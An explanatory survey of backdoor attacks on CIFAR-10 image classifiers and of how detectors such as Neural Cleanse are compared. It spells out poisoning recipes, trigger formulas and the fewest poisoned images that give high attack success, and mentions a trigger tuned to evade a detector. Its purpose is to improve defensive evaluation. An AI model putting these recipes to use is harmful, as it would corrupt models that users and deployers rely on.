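# Comparing backdoor detectors on CIFAR-10: Neural Cleanse, the standard trigger attacks and the limits of reported success rates

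## Backdoors, CIFAR-10 and what is being compared

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixels and outputs one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into the network and that appears only when the picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network classifies about as well as one with no backdoor, so a user who tests it on ordinary pictures sees nothing wrong. Many papers call a backdoor a Trojan.

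Since 2017, researchers have published many attacks that plant backdoors and many defences that look for them or try to disable them. A paper on a new defence often includes a table comparing it with older ones, including Neural Cleanse (2019), on a small image collection called CIFAR-10. These tables are harder to interpret than they look because the defences they compare may be designed for different tasks.

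### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to output "airplane" on demand. She picks 500 images that aren't airplanes from the 50,000 in the training set, turns a small block of pixels in the bottom right corner of each one white, and changes their labels to "airplane".

The victim then trains a network in the usual way. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between its predictions and the labels. On the clean images, it can only do this by picking up what frogs and trucks look like. On the 500 poisoned images, the frog or truck doesn't help because the label contradicts it, but these images all contain a white square that the clean images lack. The network therefore learns to treat the square as evidence for "airplane" strong enough to override everything else in the picture. It still labels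 a photograph of a frog "frog", but when the square is added to that photograph, it predicts the target class, "airplane".

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this stamp-and-relabel recipe in *BadNets*, using handwritten digits and traffic signs. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters had specialised in recognising the trigger. In the traffic-sign model, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. They also tested a single bright pixel as the trigger on all 90 ordered pairs of source and target digits. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the attacker's chosen label.

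Almost every later paper reports the attack success rate and clean accuracy, and an attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly so that an untampered network misclassifies it. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial change is specific to one image, whereas a single backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images from many classes, and works because someone modified the model first.

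### What the attacker controls

The airplane recipe requires only write access to some of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who has only this access and knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training set. Around 50 poisoned images, few enough for one insider on a data-collection team to add, gave an attack success rate above 90% against face-recognition systems with about 600,000 training images.

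Gu and colleagues assumed a much more powerful attacker. In their scenario, a user outsources training to a malicious company, which may poison the data, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand, provided that the returned model has the requested architecture and passes the user's accuracy check. They used some of this freedom in certain digit attacks, where training converged only after they changed the learning rate and batch size.

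An attacker can also add a backdoor after training has finished. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) start from a published model without access to its training data. They create a trigger by searching for pixel values that strongly activate chosen neurons inside the network. They then reconstruct substitute training images from the model and retrain part of the network on them, with and without the trigger, which takes minutes to hours.

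In *BackdoorBench*, a large software benchmark, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) divide attacks into those that only poison data and those that control training. They place BadNets in the first group although Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker full control, presumably because the attack works without it. The division matters to a defender because anyone who holds the dataset can search it for poisoned images, whereas an attacker who supplies a finished model need not reveal any of them.

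The groups overlap in practice. Wu and colleagues class WaNet, which warps the image slightly, among the attacks in which the attacker controls training. *SCR* (2026), which presents a detector for poisoned training images, includes WaNet among its dirty-label attacks, which relabel poisoned images. A reader therefore cannot tell from the attack's name alone how much control the experimenter gave the attacker.

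### The dataset

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 5,000 images per class and the test set has 1,000, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew the images from the larger "80 million tiny images" collection. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the dataset's original purpose in 2009 was to evaluate generative models, which produce images. It became a classification benchmark later.

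These round numbers appear throughout the backdoor literature. For example, *SAGE* (2026) presents a method for cleaning poisoned training data and tests it against clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct. These attacks poison 10% of the target class, which is 500 images or 1% of the training set. The paper measures attack success on the 9,000 test images outside the target class.

Fast training explains much of CIFAR-10's popularity. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, puts a standard training run of ResNet-18, a common image network, at five minutes, compared with 3.29 seconds for his own method. Backdoor research needs many such runs because researchers must test each detector on many clean and backdoored models. Some detectors also need many models before they can be used at all. For its tests, *BadBone* (2026), a study of attacks on pre-trained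 vision models, built 200 clean and 200 backdoored "shadow" models on CIFAR-10. At five minutes each, 400 models would take about 33 hours on one GPU. At Jordan's speed, they would take about 22 minutes, plus a one-time set-up of a few minutes.

Researchers also use CIFAR-10 because earlier work did. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper about a new trigger design, uses it as the primary benchmark because most existing defences support it. *BadBone* notes that the released version of ABS, a 2019 detector, works only on CIFAR-10, which gives anyone who wants to include ABS in a comparison a reason to use the dataset. Each such comparison adds another CIFAR-10 result for later papers to match.

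CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, while the face-recognition models in the Neural Cleanse paper have up to 2,622. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class and then checks whether one class stands out from the rest, so on CIFAR-10 it has ten values to work with. Having so few classes also makes the method's running time easy to overlook. On a face model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total. However, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on that model, against 18% on the ten-class digit set, which suggests that results on CIFAR-10 may understate what the method can do when there are many classes.

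The images are also tiny. A 3-by-3 block covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and its nine pixels leave little room for shape or texture. Wang and colleagues used a 24-by-24 block to cover roughly the same share of a 224-by-224 face photograph. Experimenters normally add the pattern to CIFAR-10 files by program, so these tests leave out physical triggers. By contrast, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and their model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses as a physical trigger.

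A defence's score can change with the dataset even when the attack stays the same. *Checkerboard* reports results for FREAK, which screens the inputs to a model already in use. On CIFAR-10, FREAK caught 49% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean ones. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of larger photographs, it caught 30% and wrongly flagged 7%. PoisonSpot, a detector of poisoned training images, has no ImageNet-100 result because the experimenters ran out of computing resources.

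### Three jobs under one name

Papers use the word "defence" for at least three tasks, which start from different materials and deliver different things.

| Job | What the defender holds | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Model detection | A trained model, usually with some clean images | A verdict on the model, often with the suspected target class |
| Sample detection | A suspect training set, or the inputs reaching a model in use; often some clean images too | A verdict on each image |
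| Removal | A backdoored model, usually with some clean images | A changed model in which the trigger should no longer work |

Model detection is in one respect the hardest setting for a defender, who may never see a triggered image. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) makes this point when distinguishing its own detector from methods that wait for a triggered input. A defender who screens a training set does have the poisoned images, mixed in with the clean ones. The number of clean images the defender may use also varies. *SCR* allows 30 per class by default to the methods that need them, while some of its competitors need none.

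Different backdoor defenses report their results in different measures. Against its own attack on CIFAR-10, *Checkerboard* reports a p-value of 0.99 for MM-BD, a model detector, which means MM-BD did not detect the backdoor. PoisonSpot flagged 5% of the poisoned images and 74% of the clean ones. FT-SAM, a removal method, left a model with 94.5% clean accuracy and a 94.8% attack success rate. All three defenses failed, but these figures don't show which failed worst.

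Papers can score the same method in different ways. FLARE, which looks for poisoned samples in a training set, is a competitor in both *SCR* and *SAGE*. *SCR* measures the share of poisoned images a method finds and counts anything below 80% as a failure. *SAGE* evaluates the classifier that results from cleaning the data. In that evaluation, FLARE had the lowest attack success rate on three of four attacks, but its clean accuracy was between 46% and 55%, against 93% to 95% for SAGE. Its low attack success rate is of little use because the resulting classifier misclassifies about half of ordinary images.

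Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse to detect whether a model has a backdoor, reconstruct the trigger, and then disable the backdoor. "Neural Cleanse" in a results table may therefore mean either the detector or the repair procedure.

### From BadNets to shared benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse in 2019 against two backdoor attacks, BadNets (2017) and the Trojaning attack (2018). For BadNets, they trained their own models on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), YouTube Face (faces) and PubFig (faces). For the Trojaning attack, they used two infected face-recognition models, built on VGG-Face, that Liu and colleagues had shared. They did not use CIFAR-10.

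Other researchers soon applied Neural Cleanse to CIFAR-10. *ABS*, published in November 2019, trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class, then ran Neural Cleanse on it to show the method's weaknesses. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) still uses Neural Cleanse as one of its five baselines.

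Comparisons did not keep up with the growing number of attacks and defences. Wu and colleagues complain that researchers typically test a new method against a few earlier ones, on a few models and datasets, and under differing assumptions about the attacker. Shared collections such as TrojAI and TrojanZoo were early responses to this problem. BackdoorBench is larger, with 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 evaluations of attacks against defences across four datasets and four network architectures.

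Wang and colleagues published no CIFAR-10 figures in the Neural Cleanse paper, so later authors have no original result to reproduce before comparing the method with others. Whoever runs Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 chooses the network, the trigger and the supply of clean images, and is often presenting a rival method. A benchmark can hold these settings constant within its own tables, but its Neural Cleanse scores still can't be checked against an original CIFAR-10 result.

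## Choosing the attack: patch, blended and watermark triggers

Testing Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 requires planting backdoors in models. Results tables list the usual attacks as "BadNets", "Blend" and "Trojan". Each name covers several triggers, and two triggers called "blend" differ in size by a factor of more than 100. One formula describes most of these triggers and lets a reader compare their sizes.

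### The trigger formula

Wang and colleagues wrote the formula down as part of their search for hidden triggers, but it describes equally well how an attacker applies one:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the image with the trigger. The pattern Δ is an image of the same size as x, with three colour values per pixel. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets the pattern's opacity there. The pattern replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. Where m is 0.2, a grey value of 100 under a white pattern (255) becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

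Wang and colleagues measure the size of a trigger by its mask norm, the sum of all the values in m. The three colour channels share one mask, so a fully covered pixel adds 1 to the norm rather than 3. The largest possible norm on CIFAR-10 is therefore 1,024.

| Trigger on a 32-by-32 image | Pixels covered | Opacity | Mask norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch, blended | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 3-by-3 patch, opaque | 9 | 1 | 9 |
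| Opaque shape covering 7% of the image | about 72 | 1 | about 72 |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 1,024 | 0.15 | 153.6 |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 1,024 | 0.2 | 204.8 |

These numbers matter because Neural Cleanse looks for a class to which the model will assign inputs after an unusually small mask is applied. If an attacker has planted a working trigger of norm 9, the target class must have a mask of norm 9, because the trigger itself provides one. A trigger of norm 204.8 guarantees only a mask of that size, and classes with no backdoor may well have masks as small or smaller.

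The mask norm is a poor guide to what a person would notice. An opaque white patch has a norm of only 9 but is easy to see. Wu and colleagues use BadNets as their example of a visible trigger and list Blended among the invisible ones, even though Blended's default norm is over 20 times larger.

### BadNets patches

For a BadNets patch, m is 1 inside a small block and 0 everywhere else. Gu and colleagues put either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is always dark in the clean digits, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

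Adding a trigger to a CIFAR-10 photograph does not always change it. If the pixels under the mask already have the pattern's colour, x equals Δ there and the formula returns the original image. For example, a white patch changes nothing in the corner of a photograph of a car against a white background. The experimenter still counts that picture as triggered, although the network receives the original pixels.

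The *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) lists the benchmark's default BadNets trigger as a 3-by-3 block of pure white in the bottom right corner, flush with the edges, with a norm of 9. The default attack is all-to-one, so the model should classify triggered images from every class as one target class, here class 0 ("airplane" in CIFAR-10's usual order). Gu and colleagues instead relabelled every digit as the next one up, except in their attacks on single pairs of digits. The benchmark's "BadNets" therefore uses their method of stamping images but a different labelling scheme.

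Other papers change the stamp as well. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, the CIFAR-10 BadNets trigger is a 3-by-3 patch of random colours at a random position, fixed for every image in a given attack. The norm is again 9, but a patch of random colours is much less likely than a white one to match the background. An experimenter who redraws the patch for each model also samples a range of triggers, whereas ten models with the white corner block all share one trigger.

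BadNets is the easiest attack for a detector that searches for small masks, because its trigger is compact, opaque and identical in every image. A detector that fails on BadNets is unlikely to catch subtler attacks.

### Two meanings of "blend"

Chen and colleagues introduced the blended trigger in their 2017 work on face recognition. Their formula is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the pattern and α its opacity, which is the common formula with m set to α at every pixel. They tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise with each value drawn uniformly from 0 to 255. People noticed the cartoon at a lower opacity than the noise.

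In the blended attack described by Chen and colleagues, the attacker can use a faint pattern in the training images, so that someone checking the data is less likely to notice it, and a more opaque one to trigger the backdoor later. They found that the attack success rate rose with the opacity of the later pattern, and that 115 poisoned images could be enough for a success rate above 80%.

Blending a trigger over a whole photograph is hard to do physically, because the attacker would have to alter everything the camera records. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried accessories such as glasses. Here m is 1 on the pixels the glasses cover and 0 elsewhere, so the trigger is a BadNets patch in the shape of glasses. They also tried a "blended accessory", which combines the two ideas by setting m to α on the glasses and 0 elsewhere. In one experiment they trained with purple sunglasses at an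 opacity of 0.2 and tested with fully opaque ones, reaching a success rate above 90% with 57 poisoned images.

Blending a trigger over the whole image and blending one over a small region both come from the same 2017 paper, and later authors have used the same short name for either. By default, BackdoorBench blends the Hello Kitty image over the whole picture at an opacity of 0.2, which gives a norm of 204.8. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* uses "blend" for a random 3-by-3 patch at the same opacity, which gives a norm of 1.8. The first norm is about 114 times the second, so opacity alone doesn't distinguish the two attacks.

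Triggers differ even within one research group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, blended Hello Kitty into CIFAR-10 images at an opacity of 0.15, which gives a norm of 153.6. David Miller and George Kesidis co-wrote both that paper and the 2025 paper with the small patch. The 2025 paper also includes a blended trigger designed to defeat the paper's own detector. This trigger mixes 8-by-8 crops of a dog's face into the image at opacities from 0.2 to 0.8, so its norm ranges from 12.8 to 51.2.

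The citation doesn't help much either. The 2025 paper credits "blend" to Wang and colleagues, not to Chen and colleagues. The formula in the Neural Cleanse paper allows partial opacity, but only so that an optimiser can adjust the mask smoothly during its search. The backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted with the BadNets method were opaque white squares. They also wrote that earlier attacks used only mask values of 0 and 1, which overlooks the blends that Chen and colleagues had published in 2017.

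A whole-image blend tests whether a detector depends on the trigger being small, while a blended 3-by-3 patch tests whether it can find a trigger that is compact but faint. The blended patch has a smaller mask norm than the BadNets patch. Neural Cleanse might do well on one kind of blend and badly on the other, and both results would be listed under "Blend".

Two attacks called Blended can also differ in whether the trigger has the same opacity in training and testing. The documentation for BackdoorBench's *attack.Blended* lists separate opacities for training and test images, but the benchmark's published list of defaults gives only one value, 0.2. If an experimenter trains at 0.2 and tests at 0.5, the attack success rate is measured with a trigger whose norm is 512. A paper that reports a single opacity should make clear that it applies at both stages.

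### The Trojan square and the Trojan watermark

In a BadNets or blended attack, the attacker picks the pattern freely. When she starts from a trained model, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues, she first chooses a shape for the mask, such as a square or a logo. She then picks one or a few neurons in an internal layer that respond strongly to the pixels inside that shape, and uses gradient descent to adjust those pixels to bring the neurons close to a high target value. In the paper's example, a plain Apple logo gives the chosen neuron a value of 0.1, and the same logo with tuned colours gives it 10. Finally, she retrains the layers after those neurons so that high values there lead to the target class.

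Liu and colleagues tune the trigger's pixels to excite a chosen neuron because an arbitrary logo tends to affect most neurons slightly and none of them strongly. Retraining would have to enlarge many weights to turn that weak signal into a confident wrong answer, and this would damage the model's behaviour on ordinary images. They also tried tuning the pixels to excite the output for the target class directly, but this worked poorly. The pixels under the mask may have too little influence on that output, and no layers remain after it for the attacker to retrain.

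The triggers that later papers call "Trojan square" and "Trojan watermark" come from the two infected face models on which Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse. The square sits in the bottom right corner, and the watermark consists of text and a symbol. Wang and colleagues report that each covers 7% of the image, with attack success rates of 99.9% for the square and 97.6% for the watermark. They give mask norms of 3,481 for the square and 3,598 for the watermark on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Since 3,481 is 59 squared, they evidently counted the square as a fully opaque block 59 pixels wide. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the trigger in their face demonstration as a semi-transparent stamp. If the shared square was also semi-transparent, its true norm is lower, about 1,740 at half opacity.

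To use these triggers on CIFAR-10, the experimenter has to shrink them by a factor of seven in each direction, so 49 pixels of the face photograph become one. The norms fall to about 71 and 73. A square 59 pixels wide would shrink to 8.4 pixels, so the experimenter must use 8 by 8 (6.25% of the image) or 9 by 9 (7.9%) instead. Shrinking degrades the watermark more, because a letter stroke seven pixels thick becomes one pixel wide.

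Shrinking the picture also removes the pixel-by-pixel optimisation that made it a Trojan trigger, because resizing typically averages neighbouring values and blurs the colours. Even a perfect copy would be tuned to neurons in VGG-Face, and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has different neurons. An experimenter who pastes the shrunken image into training pictures and relabels them is running a BadNets attack with a larger and more colourful patch.

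A faithful version would start from a trained CIFAR-10 network, choose neurons inside it, optimise a new pattern within the smaller shape and retrain the later layers. This procedure can't be followed directly when the experimenter trains the victim network from scratch on poisoned data, as in most CIFAR-10 comparisons, because the neurons that the trigger should excite don't yet exist when the attacker prepares the images. The attacker could tune the pattern on a substitute network, but the attack would then depend on the victim network developing similar neurons. Readers can't tell from a table entry labelled "Trojan WM" which of these procedures produced it. BackdoorBench's original set of eight attacks includes neither the square nor the watermark, so it doesn't provide a default version.

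The difference could affect a comparison of detectors. On the two shared face models, Neural Cleanse found masks with norms of only 311 and 574 that differed from the attacker's triggers in position and appearance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the neuron-based method, which has side effects on other neurons and so lets a wider range of patterns activate the backdoor. The original attack therefore tests whether a detector can succeed without recovering the attacker's pattern. A pasted copy has no such side effects by design, so detecting it is weak evidence that a detector would also catch the original.

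The word "watermark" can also be confusing because it has two meanings in the backdoor literature. In "Trojan watermark" it refers only to how the trigger looks. Elsewhere it means a mark that the owner of a dataset adds to some images so that any model trained on them will react to it, which lets the owner show later that someone used the data. This second kind of watermark need not look like text or a logo.

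Detectors can also exploit the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels that patches create. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) separated these high-frequency changes from gradual ones across the image, and found that many existing triggers leave strong high-frequency traces, unlike natural photographs. The paper also proposed a smoother trigger without these traces, which BackdoorBench includes as its "low frequency" attack. This attack is mainly useful for testing methods that inspect the images themselves, since screening for abrupt pixel changes may catch a pasted square but miss the smooth pattern.

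### The other attacks usually in the tables

Four further attacks appear in many CIFAR-10 comparisons. Two of them, label-consistent and SIG, are clean-label attacks.

In the label-consistent attack, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the attacker uses a separately trained clean network to slightly alter pictures that really belong to the target class, until the internal features of each resemble those of a triggered picture from another class. The benchmark limits the alteration to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, so an altered airplane still looks like an airplane and carries the label "airplane". The attack tests defences that depend on wrong labels. Activation Clustering, for example, relies on the network's internal features separating the images labelled as the target class into two groups, the smaller of which is poisoned. That smaller group consists of frogs and trucks labelled "airplane"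 after a BadNets attack, but after a label-consistent attack every image in the class is an airplane, so the separation depends on the altered features alone.

SIG lays a sinusoidal signal, a regular wave of lighter and darker stripes, over images of the target class. BackdoorBench sets its strength to 40 brightness levels and its frequency to 6. Because the labels stay correct and the wave covers the whole image, the attack challenges both methods that look for mislabelled images and methods that look for compact triggers.

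WaNet's trigger is a fixed warp that shifts pixels to new positions, rather than a pattern. The attacker controls training and uses that control to make sure that only this warp activates the backdoor. Each pixel's new colour comes from elsewhere in the same image, so no fixed Δ can reproduce the effect for every image. WaNet therefore tests whether a detector works on a trigger that the formula doesn't describe.

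The input-aware attack trains a second network alongside the classifier to generate a different trigger for each image. The formula still describes each triggered image, but m and Δ change from one image to the next. The attack is aimed at Neural Cleanse's assumption, since Neural Cleanse searches for a single mask and pattern that work on many images. BackdoorBench sets the density of the attack's masks to 0.032, which would give a mask norm of about 33 on CIFAR-10 if the average mask value matched that setting.

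Some tables also include triggers that add a fixed amount to the image. The 1-pixel attack in the 2025 paper raises all three colour values of one pixel by 75 levels. This attack doesn't fit the formula, even though it resembles a tiny patch, because the formula changes a pixel by m·(Δ − x), which depends on the colour already there. With a white pattern, raising a value of 55 by 75 levels takes an opacity of 0.375, while raising a value of 155 by the same amount takes 0.75. No fixed pair of m and Δ adds 75 to both, whatever the pattern colour. The chessboard attack also adds a fixed amount, in a faint grid over the whole image, using 3 levels in the 2025 paper and 2 in the work of Li and colleagues.

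The label "additive" is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues give Blended as their example of an additive trigger, because the attacker sums two weighted images. Li and colleagues treat blending and adding as separate mechanisms, with an opaque patch as a special case of blending. Their distinction is more useful for choosing attacks because it matches how detectors search. Neural Cleanse looks for a mask and a pattern, while PT-RED, another detector, looks for the smallest fixed change that, when added to images of one class, makes the model classify them as another. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* warns that such detectors may fail when the attacker uses a different mechanism from the one they assume. A comparison that uses only patches tests Neural Cleanse on the kind of trigger it was built to find, and one that uses only chessboards does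 the same for PT-RED.

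## Setting trigger size and poisoning rate

The experimenter chooses how large and opaque to make the trigger and how many training images will carry it. These settings vary widely between papers. For Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues used white squares covering about 1% of the image and poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, which would be 5,000 to 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Guangmingmei Yang, David Miller and George Kesidis used a patch of about the same relative size but poisoned only 50 CIFAR-10 images.

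### What a poisoning rate counts

When the poisoning rate is a share of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, 0.1% is 50 images, 1% is 500 and 10% is 5,000. Yang and colleagues calculate the rate this way, as do Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, a study of ownership marks for datasets. Other papers use different denominators.

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones et al., 2020) defines the rate as the share of the target class's images replaced with poisoned ones. Its usual setting of 10% is therefore 1% of a CIFAR-10 training set. The experiments also held back part of the data and trained on about 61% of it, or about 3,040 images per class, so "10%" meant roughly 300 poisoned images rather than the 5,000 that 10% of the full training set would be.

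They also give an "effective" rate, which they describe as the share of all training images that are poisoned. Their formula divides by the number of images in the source classes only, but their worked example on flower photographs divides by the size of the whole training set. For an attack that draws on nine CIFAR-10 classes, the formula gives 1.1% and the example's method gives 1%. For an attack that draws on one class, the formula gives 10% and the example's method still gives 1%.

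Li, Wang and colleagues, who developed the CEPA detector, put the trigger on 100 images from each of the nine non-target classes, for a total of 900 images, or 1.8% of the training set. WaNet, the warping attack, needed 900 images per class to work about as well, for a total of 8,100 images, or 16.2%. However, the caption to their success rates gives 1.8% for all four attacks.

In their account of handwritten digits, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) give a default ratio of poisoned to clean images of 50% in *Universal Litmus Patterns*. This ratio is hard to convert to a poisoning rate for CIFAR-10. Each of their attacks takes images from a single source class. If the ratio applies within that class, one in three of its images carries the trigger, or about 1,670 images (3.3% of the training set). If it applies to the whole training set, the attack needs about 16,700 triggered images, more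 than three times as many as the source class contains. The first reading is more plausible, but the uncertainty is too large to compare rates.

Two attacks with the same poisoning rate can produce different class sizes. An attacker who relabels images in place moves them out of their own classes and into the target class. At a rate of 10%, the target class doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 images, and at 20% it triples. Truong and colleagues keep class sizes constant by deleting one clean target-class image for every poisoned image they add and leaving the clean original in its own class. The model then has fewer clean examples of the target class to learn from.

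Yang and colleagues also test a mixed-label attack, which has two poisoning rates. The attacker relabels triggered images from one source class as the target class and also adds the trigger to images from other classes without changing their labels, so that the model learns to misclassify only triggered images from the source class. The paper lists these attacks by the relabelled share alone, so an entry of 0.1% means 50 relabelled images plus 50 with correct labels, or 0.2% in total. With the relabelled share fixed at 0.1%, raising the correctly labelled share from zero to 0.3% lowered attack success from 92% to 89%. It also cut the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigned to the target class from 54% to 12%.

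### Where clean-label attacks run out of images

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image must already belong to the target class, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. Poisoning 5% of the training set therefore uses half of that class, and poisoning 10% uses all of it. A dirty-label attack can poison the other 45,000 images, so the same percentage takes a much smaller share of the images available.

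The label-consistent attack poisons only images from the target class, which makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Yang and colleagues measured 88.5% attack success and 91.8% clean accuracy, against 91.6% for models with no backdoor. The untouched half of the class was evidently enough for normal performance. Li, Bai and colleagues ran the attack at 10%, the whole class, with larger alterations to the images, and clean accuracy fell to 82.9%, against 92.5% with no attack. BadNets at the same rate lowered clean accuracy by one point.

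Accuracy probably fell because the model never saw an unmodified picture of the target class in training and so fails to recognise one. Failing on an entire class would lower a ten-class model's accuracy by nine or ten points, and the observed drop was 9.6. Measuring accuracy for each class would confirm or rule this out. Whatever the cause, a user who checked the model's accuracy would notice the drop, so the attack is no longer stealthy at this poisoning rate.

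The ceiling on the poisoning rate falls as the number of classes grows. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, Li, Bai and colleagues could poison at most 2% of the training set with the label-consistent attack, but they poisoned 10% for the other attacks. The label-consistent attack succeeded on 30% of test images and BadNets on 100%. Some of that gap must come from the label-consistent attack itself, which is known to work less well with many classes, but BadNets also had five times as many poisoned images.

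A dirty-label attack from one source class has the same 5,000-image limit on CIFAR-10, unless the attacker reuses images.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a class one attacker could realistically supply by searching Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counting how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). Someone who controlled that source could poison 5% to 14% of one class, or 0.5% to 1.4% of a balanced ten-class dataset. A rate of 10% of the dataset is therefore far too high for an attacker who plants images on the web, though an insider who can edit the whole dataset has no such limit.

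### How many poisoned images a backdoor needs

Yang and colleagues set each attack to the lowest poisoning rate that gave a success rate of about 90%, because weakly planted backdoors are harder to detect. They trained ten models per attack, using ResNet-18 or its close variant PreActResNet-18. The table gives each attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10. Bpp uses a reduced range of colour values as its trigger.

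| Attack | All-to-one: rate (images) | Success | One-to-one: rate (images) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, opaque 3-by-3 patch | 0.1% (50) | 99.9% | 0.1% (50) | 92.2% |
| Chessboard, 3 levels | 0.5% (250) | 99.9% | 0.2% (100) | 90.5% |
| 1-pixel, 75 levels | 0.5% (250) | 91.3% | 3% (1,500) | 93.0% |
| Bpp | 1% (500) | 99.6% | 1% (500) | 100% |
| Blend, 3-by-3 patch at 0.2 opacity | 5% (2,500) | 96.9% | 2% (1,000) | 90.5% |
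| WaNet | 5% (2,500) | 84.5% | 5% (2,500) | 91.0% |
| Input-aware | 5% (2,500) | 91.7% | 3% (1,500) | 87.0% |
| Label-consistent | 5% (2,500) | 88.5% | not tested | |

Some of these rates are probably above the true minimum. Fifty opaque patches gave 99.9%, well over the target of 90%, so fewer might have been enough. The same goes for the chessboard and Bpp.

The two 3-by-3 patches are the most useful pair to compare because they have the same area and the experimenters used the same network and training settings for both. Lowering the opacity from 1 to 0.2 raised the number of poisoned images needed from 50 to 2,500. At an opacity of 0.2, the trigger can change a colour value by at most 51 levels out of 255. This fiftyfold increase is specific to this setting. On German traffic signs, with a different network, the same two triggers needed poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, a fivefold increase.

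A faint trigger doesn't always need many poisoned images. The chessboard changes each pixel by only 3 levels but covers the whole picture, and poisoning 250 images was enough. Truong and colleagues found something similar with a faint sine wave over the whole image. They varied the poisoning rate on the NasNet network, with "truck" as the target because it was the hardest CIFAR-10 class to attack. The sine wave was extremely effective with 2% of the target class poisoned, or 0.2% of the training set. A black square placed at random positions did only moderately well, even at rates they considered impractically high.

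The percentage also hides the absolute number of images. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, from 500 images with 5 poisoned to 50,000 images with 500 poisoned. They tested two backdoor attacks:

- The clean-label backdoor attack, an early form of the label-consistent attack, succeeded in 6% of trials with 5 poisoned images and 4% with 200. Success then rose to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500.
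- The hidden-trigger attack alters training images so that the network's internal features resemble those of patched pictures, and the patch itself appears only at test time. It rose from 26% with 5 poisoned images to 62% with 400, then dropped to 53% with 500.

These percentages come from repeated trials with one triggered test image each, so they are less precise than a rate measured over thousands of test images. An estimate near 50% from 100 trials has a standard error of 5 points. The jump from 4% to 92% is far too big to be noise.

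Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone does not describe an attacker's budget. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned images, because the number of clean images grew too. In the clean-label attack, the victim trains a network from scratch for 100 passes over the data in batches of 128. That is about 400 weight updates with 500 images and about 39,000 with 50,000 images. The small runs may have failed because the network had little chance to learn anything, including the trigger.

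In another test, the training set stayed at 2,500 images while the number of poisoned images rose from 25 to 250. The clean-label attack's success rate fell from 5% to 1%, and the hidden-trigger attack's stayed at 10%. The victim froze the layers of a network already trained on another dataset and trained only a new final layer. If the frozen layers barely respond to the trigger, extra poisoned images can do little to make the final layer respond to it.

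In an even more extreme case, Li, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker control of training and had her optimise the backdoor both to work and to evade their detector. With half the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded only 75% of the time and clean accuracy was 83%. A high poisoning rate can therefore be a sign that an attack works poorly.

High poisoning rates can hide differences between attacks. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Li, Bai and colleagues measured 100% success for both BadNets and a blended attack at an opacity of only 0.1, so the success figures don't show which trigger is easier to learn.

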